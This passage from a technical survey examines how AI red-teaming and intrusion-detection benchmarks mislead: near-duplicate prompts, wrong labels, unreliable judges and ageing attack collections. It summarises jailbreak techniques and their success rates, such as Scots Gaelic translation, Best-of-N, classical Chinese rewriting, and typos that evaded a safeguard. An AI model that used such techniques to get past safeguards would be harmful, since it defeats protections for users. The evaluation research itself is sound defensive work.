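The results also depend on the embedding. Many AdvBench prompts open with the same few phrases, which can make some embeddings rate nearly every pair as similar. Golchin and Wetter chose all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to reduce this effect. It seems to have worked, since Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used the same model and found an average similarity of only 0.19 within the benchmarks. Maths problems are still an imperfect comparison. They usually run to several sentences with different names and objects, whereas an AdvBench prompt is one short sentence, so two AdvBench prompts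 with different aims may look more alike than they are. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap between 11% and 94%.

AdvBench's repetition probably comes from how its creators generated it. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they wrote 50 harmful requests by hand, then repeatedly showed a model five of them at random and asked for ten more. Producing 520 requests this way takes at least 52 rounds, all using examples from the same 50 requests. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which describes a guardrail model for Southeast Asian languages, warns that synthetic safety datasets often contain near-duplicates that add size but not variety.

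### Effective sample size

Ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. Survey statisticians measure this overlap with the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If a model always treats the prompts in a cluster alike, *ρ* is 1 and each cluster counts as one observation. If prompts in the same cluster are no more alike in their results than prompts from different clusters, *ρ* is 0. For *n* prompts in clusters of average size *m*, the effective sample size is

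$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. When cluster sizes vary, the average size is a reasonable approximation, but it understates the design effect if a few clusters are very large.

Suppose that 520 prompts fall into 100 clusters, so *m* is 5.2, and that *ρ* is 0.8. These values of *m* and *ρ* are assumptions, not measurements of AdvBench. The design effect is then 1 + 4.2 × 0.8 = 4.36, and the effective sample size is 520/4.36, or about 119.

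Now suppose that a model refuses all 520 prompts. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and the usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 520 independent prompts the bound is 0.57%, but with 119 it is 2.5%. The result depends heavily on *ρ*:

| Assumed *ρ* | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the failure rate |
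|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 283 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 168 | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 119 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Near-duplicate prompts can change what a tester is entitled to conclude. Kaur calculates that if a model's true failure rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 independent prompts to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%. A corpus of 520 prompts seems to meet that standard, but it doesn't if its effective size is only 119.

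Kaur also warns that putting an effective sample size into this formula is only a rough approximation. The beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own failure rate, is better. For 104 clusters of five prompts with *ρ* at 0.8, it gives a bound of about 2.0%. The rough method therefore somewhat overstates the bound here, but the better bound is still three and a half times the bound for independent prompts.

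A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for close variants of one question. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.84 on GSM-Symbolic, which creates maths problems by changing the details in a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.65 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.24 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the right score only 51% of the time. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, reports an average correlation of about 0.9 among questions built from the same rule. With about 45 questions per rule, its effective size is only 127 to 133 questions.

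*ρ* is much lower for looser groupings. Qiu found a median of 0.034 for programming tasks from the same software project. Near-duplicate requests are probably closer to the maths variants, but models don't always treat paraphrases alike. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a dataset built to find cases where a model accepts one harmless phrasing and rejects a near-equivalent. Testers should therefore measure *ρ* for their own corpus.

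They can't measure it from a clean result, however, because a model that refuses everything produces no variation to divide up. They have to estimate it from models or attacks that produce some failures. Qiu's results suggest that borrowing an estimate from other systems works reasonably well. On the programming benchmark, results from ten earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3% in most of the designs tested, though individual systems varied more.

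### Scoring by cluster

The remedy is to group the prompts by what they ask for, score by group, and report the effective sample size. For *K* clusters, with $n_k$ prompts in cluster *k* and $y_{ki}=1$ for a harmful answer, the cluster-weighted ASR is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}y_{ki}$$

Suppose that AdvBench's 24 bomb-making requests form one of 100 clusters, and that the others contain about five prompts each. If every cluster has equal weight, a model that fails only on the 24 bomb-making requests has an ASR of 1%, while a model that fails on one prompt in each of 24 other clusters has an ASR of about 4.8%. Both models have an ordinary ASR of 4.6%.

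Keeping one prompt per cluster is simpler, but it discards information. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) criticises a pruned version of AdvBench for having close to one query per topic, which makes it more susceptible to noise. Keeping several phrasings per cluster also lets a tester report the share of clusters with at least one failure, which is useful because an attacker needs only one phrasing that works.

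The standard error should reflect the clusters as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for the ordinary average, and reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. With $s_{ic}$ as the score on question *i* in cluster *c* and $\bar s$ as the overall average, the calculation is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

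Errors in the same direction within a cluster add up before squaring, so they raise the standard error more than if they were squared separately. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For the cluster-weighted ASR, a tester can treat the *K* cluster averages as *K* observations.

Neither calculation works for a clean result, because every deviation is zero, which makes the standard error zero. Small test sets are a problem too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on clustered questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was reliable at every sample size. Kaur therefore recommends reporting the exact bound for the nominal number of prompts and a second bound from a model that allows for clustering.

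A report should give the numbers of prompts and clusters, the value of *ρ* and its source, and the effective sample size. Since the clusters depend on the embedding and the threshold, the maintainers should also publish the cluster assignments so that others can try alternatives.

Repeated answers to the same prompt need the same treatment. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a response was harmful. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found none that reported how much the results within a test depended on one another.

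## Wrong labels, disputed labels and attacks that did not work

A bad label can make a correct decision look like a mistake. Some labels are plain errors that contradict the facts, such as the label "attack" on a routine software update. Others are disputed because they depend on a rule that reasonable people or companies disagree about, such as whether a chatbot may argue for an extreme political position. A third kind counts an attack as a success even though it achieved nothing. Rechecking the facts corrects plain errors, but disputed labels and failed attacks require a decision about what the label means.

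### Labels by address and time in CIC-IDS2017

Sharafaldin and colleagues presented CIC-IDS2017 as meeting eleven criteria for a valid dataset, including labelling. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) re-examined the raw packets and the code that turned them into flows, and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data.

The dataset's makers knew which machines had attacked which, and when. They labelled every flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack's time window as part of that attack, without checking the flow's contents. *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021) describes this as one of the most widely used labelling methods because it is simple. It is also hard to see how anyone could have read all 2.8 million flows. But the published time windows were imprecise, and Engelen and colleagues had to adjust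 them before they could reproduce the labels.

CICFlowMeter, the program that built the flows, also ended some of them too early. Most of the attacks used TCP, in which a connection closes only after each side has sent a packet marked FIN to show that it has finished sending data. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the last few packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label. These leftover flows contained no attack, but they made up 25.9% of the dataset and as much as half of some attack classes. They could also cause the program to swap the source and destination of a later flow. The labelling rule depended on the flow's direction, so some attacks were then labelled "benign".

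The largest attack class, DoS Hulk, contains traffic from an attack that was ineffective because the dataset's makers used an outdated tool. The tool was supposed to hold the web server's connections open, but it requested that each one be closed. The label is correct if it means only that someone ran the tool against the server, but not if "denial of service" means that the server stopped serving users.

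### The "Attempted" label

In many other attacks, individual connections failed. In the Bot class, the computer that controlled the infected machines rejected two out of three of their connections. In the classes for web password guessing and cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page), most flows contained no data from the attacker.

Engelen and colleagues added "Attempted" to the attack name in the labels of such flows. They did this whenever the attacker's side of the connection had sent no data, except in port scans, which don't need to send any. By their counts, this changed the labels of about 9,100 flows, or 2% of the attack flows that remained after they had repaired the leftovers.

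They then trained a random forest on three quarters of the flows and tested it on the rest, counting "Attempted" flows as benign:

| Class | Attack flows before the new label | Attack flows after | F1, original data | F1, leftovers repaired | F1, new label added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
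| Weighted average, all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average didn't move because it weights each class by its size. With $n_c$ flows in class *c* and *n* flows in total,

$$F_1^{\text{avg}}=\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,F_{1,c}$$

The original data had 1,956 Bot flows out of about 2.83 million, or 0.07%. Raising the F1 for Bot from 0 to 1 would have raised the average by only 0.0007. A researcher who reported only the average could not have noticed that the detector missed more than half of the Bot flows.

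Repairing the leftovers at first lowered the F1 score for the Bot class. Engelen and colleagues think that where the score fell, the leftovers had been easier for the classifier to recognise than the attacks, so correcting the data removed some easy cases.

The final score of 0.99 is probably too high as well. The classifier trained on the original data recognised Bot traffic by its reset packets, a sign of failed connections. On the corrected data, the absence of reset packets became an important feature, and this may be no more closely related to what a botnet does. The new label also follows a simple rule about the data sent. Flow statistics record how much data each side sent, so the classifier may partly have learned that rule.

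"Attempted" is not the only reasonable label for these flows. In two of the denial-of-service classes, connections seem to have failed because the attack had already brought the server down. Engelen and colleagues justify their label for detectors that examine each flow in isolation and can't link a failed connection to a larger attack. For a detector that examines many flows together, a burst of failed connections might be the best evidence of an attack.

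### CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and attacks on closed ports

In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reviewed CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They found many undocumented errors in attack execution, feature calculation, documentation and labels. Liu and colleagues worked out the labelling rules, which had never been public, then corrected and released them. They strongly recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset also release its labelling rules. The setup for their *CNS2022 Code* includes deleting a stray file from the 2018 data, because it contains the previous day's traffic and creates duplicate flows. Others have released rival corrections, including the LYCOS-IDS2017 dataset in *Network Intrusion Detection*.

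In *Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022) inspected 67 attack classes in five datasets. Twenty contained mislabelled flows, and six contained attacks that had no effect on their target. In another 11, the researchers couldn't identify the attack or say why the traffic was malicious.

Flood later gave examples of each kind. TON_IoT is a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, and 55% of the working flows in its denial-of-service class were DNS requests, which are routine lookups unrelated to the attack. CSE-CIC-IDS2018's Infiltration class, whose labels caused confusion in the CADE experiment, had whole stages of the attack labelled as benign.

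Several attacks failed because they targeted closed ports, which are numbered entry points to a machine where no program is listening. Flood found such attacks in TON_IoT's backdoor class, in the theft class of a similar dataset called Bot-IoT, and in CSE-CIC-IDS2018's class for guessing file-transfer passwords. None of the 38 papers Flood examined commented on failed attacks or adjusted its tests for them. Flood accepts that a detector may reasonably look for failed attacks, but argues that datasets should label them as failures.

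Automatic checks for wrong labels can easily miss a failed attack. Flood's check finds the four flows most similar to each flow and flags it if they mostly have a different label. The password-guessing class in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and DoS Hulk in CIC-IDS2017 both got perfect scores on this check, because the failed flows resembled each other and had the same label. A separate check for near-identical traffic picked out both classes, but it doesn't show why the traffic is so uniform, so someone still has to look at the packets.

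### Compliance without usable help

An attack on a language model can also fail when the model agrees to a harmful request but produces nothing useful. Souly and colleagues describe an earlier paper that reported a 43% attack success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The paper's example was a truncated answer that seemed to begin bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the full bomb-making answers contained nothing an attacker could act on.

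StrongREJECT's judge therefore scores usefulness as well as willingness. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that agrees enthusiastically but gets the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63.

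To test StrongREJECT's judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating. The oldest kind of judge, which searches for refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success, scored answers 0.48 higher on average than people did, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also ranked jailbreaks partly in reverse, and its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39. StrongREJECT's judge scored answers only 0.01 too high on average and had a correlation of 0.85. HarmBench's judge did almost as well, at 0.01 and 0.82.

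The ranking may have reversed because some jailbreaks make a model more likely to comply but less competent, and a judge that checks only for refusals overrates them. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model with no safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that most often overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

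StrongREJECT's score is an estimate of how much usable help a response gives, and a much better one than the absence of a refusal. But neither the judge nor the human raters tried the instructions out, so a detailed, convincing set of instructions could score well even if a mistake makes it useless.

### How far judges are wrong

An automated judge that agrees well with people on one set of answers may not do so on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers that StrongREJECT's smaller, fine-tuned judge had already marked as harmful, drawn from five attacks on four open models using 100 HarmBench requests. People rated more than 6,400 answers, as did four other judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests,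 and 58% of the time on Gemma 27B's. Averaging the judges' scores didn't fix the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong rating.

False alarms help some attacks more than others. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge considers most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags a share *q* of harmless answers, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* harmless answers is

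$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With *q* at 0.1% and *N* at 1,000, this is 63%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR according to the judge, but the lowest after *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack (the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful).

However, the "near chance" accuracy was measured on answers that were hard to judge. Overall accuracy would be higher on ordinary tests, which include many plain refusals that are easy to judge. People saw only answers that the first judge had flagged, so the study couldn't measure how many harmful answers that judge missed, and the precision correction doesn't account for them either. The raters also scored compliance, and counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. This would have lowered the measured accuracy of a judge that gave low scores to useless answers.

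*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found large errors in the opposite direction. Eight judges sorted the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three lowest figures came from small models, which tended to label harmful answers as evasive, especially those written as fiction or history. Without those three judges, the range was 12.2% to 24.8%.

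On answers from another model, the smallest rate was zero. Llama 3.1 8B found no compliance in 900 answers, yet agreed with Bin Safi's reference judge on 78% of them, because most were refusals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of easy agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. From the label counts, $p_e$ is 0.60, so *κ* is 0.45. That value is a warning, but unlike a simple count of each label, it doesn't show that the judge never used one of them.

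People also found some of these answers hard to label. In Bin Safi's human check, two raters agreed on 85% of 40 answers from the first model and 79% of 38 from the second. The raters put the first model's compliance at 27%, compared with 17% for the reference judge on the same answers, although the effective sample size was only 59.

Two other results show how much agreement depends on which judges are compared. For two of the models in *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave ASRs that differed by about 30%. By contrast, in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded about 3,150 answers and marked 13% and 15% of them unsafe, respectively. Judges can reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual answers, but the close match makes it less likely that judges are unreliable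 everywhere. Because the errors go in both directions and vary with the judge, the attack and the model, no single factor would correct the ASRs in published papers.

### Labels that depend on a policy

Judges sometimes disagree without either being wrong. Bin Safi had to decide how to classify answers that explain how to protect card data when the request was to steal it. Counting them as evasions instead of refusals, together with two smaller rulings, raised one judge's non-refusal rate from 42% to 59% on the same answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. This may be partly because people agree more on what counts as violent.

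AI developers also prohibit different things. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) point out in *ClearHarm*, a dataset from the research organisation FAR.AI, that existing corpora include requests that some developers' policies allow, such as requests for medical advice or arguments for extreme political opinions. Souly and colleagues give the example of a question about cannabis edibles in the MaliciousInstruct corpus. Edibles are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered the question.

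Policies change over time, too. Souly and colleagues warned in 2024 that their own prompts might not survive changes in providers' terms, and noted that OpenAI had recently lifted its ban on military uses. A prompt is therefore prohibited only relative to a particular policy on a particular date. Let $L(x,P)$ be 1 if policy *P* prohibits answering request *x*, and 0 otherwise, and let $c(x)$ be 1 if the model gives the help requested. The ASR under that policy is

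$$\mathrm{ASR}_P=\frac{\sum_x L(x,P)\,c(x)}{\sum_x L(x,P)}$$

Suppose that ten of the 100 requests in a corpus concern a topic that the developer later permits. A model answers those ten and two of the others. Its attack success rate is 12% under the old policy and 2/90, or 2.2%, under the new one, although the model hasn't changed. If a more cautious model refuses the ten requests, those refusals become errors under the new policy. The old labels were correct when they were assigned, so the maintainers should keep them and add new, dated ones.

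Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to avoid the dispute by choosing requests that no developer would want a public model to answer. ClearHarm contains 179 such requests about biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons and malicious code, all generated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They call these requests "single-use" because the answers would be useful only for causing harm. Dual-use requests are easier to disguise. Hollinsworth and colleagues show that deleting one word from a StrongREJECT prompt turns it into an acceptable programming request whose answer would still help with the original aim.

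The ClearHarm release reported that many jailbreaks that seemed very effective on other datasets were much less helpful on ClearHarm, but it gave no figures. Even ClearHarm's narrow selection can be disputed, since security testers sometimes write malicious code for legitimate reasons. It also leaves out fraud, harassment and disinformation, which developers need to test for even though the boundaries are harder to draw. Corpus builders need to state whose rules they apply to these topics.

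### A labelling record for each item

The "Attempted" label and StrongREJECT's score both separate stages that a single "attack" or "harmful" label combines. A red-teaming corpus could record three stages in separate fields:

| Field | In network traffic | In red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The attacker tries to connect to the victim | The prompt asks for something that the policy prohibits |
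| Compliance | The connection opens and carries the attacker's data | The model tries to provide it |
| Usable harm | The attack affects its target | The answer would help someone cause the harm |

The attempt field matters most for jailbreaks that rewrite a request. If the rewriting removes everything prohibited from the request, a full answer is not a straightforward failure of the model. The tester should therefore label both the original request and the prompt the model received. If the answer would still help with the original aim, the tester can record that under usable harm.

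Other fields describe the request itself, so they need filling in only once. They should name the policy, its date and the clause that prohibits the request. Severity needs its own field, because an ordinary ASR counts help with an insult the same as help with a chemical weapon. This field should describe the harm requested, not how fully the model answered. The rating scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* runs from "least harmful" to "most harmful", but its levels describe degrees of compliance.

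The record should also include who labelled the request, their relevant expertise and how each person voted before any discussion. A request gets the same majority label whether two or all three labellers consider it prohibited, but a tester may want to exclude requests with split votes from a comparison between developers. The corpus's maintainers can also use the votes to calculate *κ*, a measure of agreement between labellers, and publish it with the count of each label.

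For each answer, the record needs the judge's name and exact version, its full instructions and the threshold for counting an answer as harmful. Souly and colleagues note that results from a remotely hosted judge may not be reproducible if the provider changes the model. The number of times the judge was run on each answer is also useful, because its verdicts can vary. Bin Safi's reference judge was run three times on each answer, and its verdicts differed for 12% of the first model's answers.

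A completed record might look like this, for an invented request to write a false news story about an election:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and date | Developer A's usage policy of 1 March 2026, clause on election disinformation |
| Severity | 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Labels on the request | Three labellers with policy training: two "prohibited", one "allowed" |
| Judge | Model B, version of 10 April 2026; published instructions; three readings; threshold 0.5 |
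| Attempt | Yes |
| Compliance | Yes, in all three readings |
| Usable harm | Low: the story names no candidate, place or date |

Labellers will often have to enter "not assessed" in the field for usable harm. Most lack the expertise to check whether instructions for a weapon work, and trying them out would be dangerous. StrongREJECT reduced this problem by using questions whose answers are easy to verify, but that option isn't available for the most severe harms. Testers can still report compliance with those requests, as long as they don't present it as proof that the model gave usable help.

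## How attack collections go out of date

A correctly labelled attack can become a poor test as attackers, defenders and technology change. Collections age for four reasons, each with a different effect on scores:

| Change | Effect on scores from an old collection |
|---|---|
| Attackers adopt new methods | Scores stay the same but no longer reflect current attacks |
| Defenders fix known attacks | ASRs fall and detection rates rise, but only for those attacks |
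| The systems under attack change | Scores can move either way, for reasons unrelated to safety |
| Ordinary use changes | Results on attacks stay the same, but the false alarm rate on old harmless items no longer applies |

New attack methods and fixes for old ones both make systems look safer on an old collection than they are against current attacks. The effects of changes to the systems are harder to interpret. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models, and only 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model. Reliable jailbreaks carried over less often to models built on a different base model, the general-purpose model that a developer trains further to make a chatbot. Switching to a new base model could therefore lower an old jailbreak's attack success rate (ASR) even if the developer did nothing to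 block it. The ASR can also rise as models become more capable, since *JailMeter* (2026) found that smaller models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks only because they couldn't follow them.

### Obsolete traffic and unmaintained labels

Smurf, one of the two attacks that dominate KDD Cup 99's test set, relied on routers that forwarded a single message to every machine on a network. In August 1999, RFC 2644, an internet standards document, required routers to have this behaviour turned off by default. For researchers who used KDD Cup 99 in the 2010s, a large part of the test was still an attack that most networks had blocked years earlier.

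The ordinary traffic aged as well. In 1998, people commonly logged in to remote machines with telnet, which has no encryption, and most web pages weren't encrypted either. By the 2010s, SSH had largely replaced telnet, and networks carried smartphone and streaming video traffic that the DARPA simulation couldn't have included. Goldschmidt and Chudá distinguish data drift, a change in the traffic itself, from concept drift, a change in how its features relate to the labels. A telnet login is an example of concept drift, since it was routine in 1998 but would look suspicious in many offices now.

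Recording new traffic doesn't solve the problem if the labels come from old detectors. MAWILab labels real traffic from a link between Japan and the United States by combining the output of several automatic detectors that nobody has maintained since 2015. If these detectors miss a new attack, its traffic gets no attack label, and a better detector that catches it appears to have raised a false alarm. A red-teaming corpus would have the same fault if its maintainers collected new prompts every month but labelled them with an old guardrail model.

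### How a random split trains on the future

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) developed a way to measure how malware detectors age. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and retested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid.

Researchers usually test such classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the apps at random into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat this until every part has served as the test. For an app from the middle of the period, about half of the training data is newer than the app itself. This matters because malware comes in families of similar variants. If a family has *m* members and a share *q* of the data goes into training, the chance that a test app has no relative in the training data is about

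$$(1-q)^{m-1}$$

If *q* is 0.9 and a family has five members, the chance is 1 in 10,000. But on a real phone, the first member of a new family always arrives before the classifier has seen any of its relatives.

The F1 scores fell steeply when Pendlebury and colleagues put the apps in order:

| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
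| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Some of the fall may be due to less training data, since the time-ordered classifiers learned from one year of apps instead of most of the apps from three years. But both classifiers did better on apps older than their training data than on newer ones, which suggests that time order also contributed to the fall.

*TESSERACT* sets three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. Harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, or the classifier may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, the time-ordered F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.96. These scores hid the ageing almost completely, because flagging every app would have scored 0.95.

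To summarise ageing in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time (AUT), the average height of the performance curve across the test months:

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{f_1}{2}+f_2+\dots+f_{N-1}+\frac{f_N}{2}\right)$$

Here $f_k$ is the score on a measure such as F1 in the *k*-th of *N* test periods. F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months would give an AUT of 0.7. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and a deep learning classifier had 0.64, but DREBIN did better for the first few months. The better choice therefore depends on how often the user can retrain. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

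The same problem affects network traffic. In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) report that performance drops substantially under stricter tests, including time-ordered ones. They also warn that preprocessing can leak information from future data into training, for example when a researcher rescales a feature using its average over the whole dataset.

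Training a detector on earlier traffic and testing it on later traffic reveals little if the recording is short. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used such a time-ordered split on the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, which covers five days. Three detectors still caught at least 96% of the later attack flows, and their false alarm rates rose only from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. The later flows came from the same staged attacks as the earlier ones, so the traffic had little time to change.

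### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) applied time-ordered testing to jailbreaks. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing websites.

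The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, where users voted on which ones worked, and drew ten a day at random. About half of the draws were weighted towards the templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest towards those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They gave each jailbreak a different harmful request.

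A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues compared it with two detectors that they retrained every week. One learned from the correct labels. The other labelled each week's prompts itself and then trained on its own labels as if they were correct. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period, at two false alarm rates:

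| Detector | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

In the last month, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 94.5% and the one retrained on its own labels caught 99.7%. Retraining recovered nearly all the detection lost to ageing, without any new human labelling.

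Retraining detectors on their own labels worked only when they started with enough data and attacks changed slowly. When the detectors started with one week of data instead of a month, monthly retraining on their own labels barely helped. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, they detected 95.6% of attacks, compared with 95.5% without retraining and 99.8% when retrained on correct labels. The detector retrained on its own labels caught only 12% of prompts from GCG, the automated attack that AdvBench was created to test, and 9% from AutoDAN, another automated attack, neither of which was in the dataset.

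To detect such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that ignores how a prompt looks. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers them. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. On the main dataset it did worse than the retrained detector, but its performance didn't decline over time.

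The simulation probably makes ageing look slower than it was. Old templates keep their votes, so the simulated novices go on using them even if they no longer work. The 3,000 prompts also come from only 76 templates, so the retrained detectors must already have been trained on many of the later ones. The dataset leaves out multi-turn jailbreaks and jailbreaks written for a single request, both of which may change faster. The rise in missed attacks is therefore better evidence that detectors age than of how fast they age.

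### How long jailbreaks keep working

Jailbreaks can circulate for months. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 of them from websites and online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. Five had attack success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

Shen and colleagues also tested jailbreaks from the largest communities on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023:

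| Version | ASR without a jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The jailbreaks worked almost as well after the June update, but most stopped working in November. But the November model was no better at refusing the same questions without a jailbreak. (The ASR for questions without a jailbreak is high partly because they include requests for legal and financial advice.) When Shen and colleagues put a simple sum inside the jailbreaks that had stopped working, the model refused to answer that too. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Putting typos in 10% of the words raised the best ASR from 47.7% to 85.7%, so the safeguard evidently depended heavily on exact wording. A tester who reran only the original prompts would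 have greatly overestimated the improvement.

Published success rates can also exaggerate the danger of old jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that earlier tests usually examined a model alone, while deployed products often add filters. Nearly every technique they tested was detected by at least one filter. But a product may not use the filter that detects a particular attack, and filters also go out of date.

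Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed a guardrail model that Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, put into service on 30 March 2026. From customers' traffic over the next three months, they selected six threats that the model handled badly. Three were styles of jailbreak, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three were topics, such as help with gambling. They then retrained the model for each threat in turn. Averaging their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, gives:

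| Test sets | March version | After six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Six new threats | 58 | 98 |
| Six public benchmarks | 85 | 87 |

Scores on the public benchmarks barely reflected either the weakness or the repair. The average of 58 exaggerates the model's weakness against new threats in general, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that the model handled badly. Some of these researchers also work for Sangfor. But neither point explains why the benchmark scores changed so little while the model improved so much.

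The harmless prompts in a test need updating too, as one of the six threats shows. On role-play prompts, the March version caught 97% of the harmful ones but wrongly blocked 67% of the harmless ones. If more people write harmless prompts in a style that a guardrail model often blocks, its false alarm rate will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

### Saturation and the limits of chat prompts

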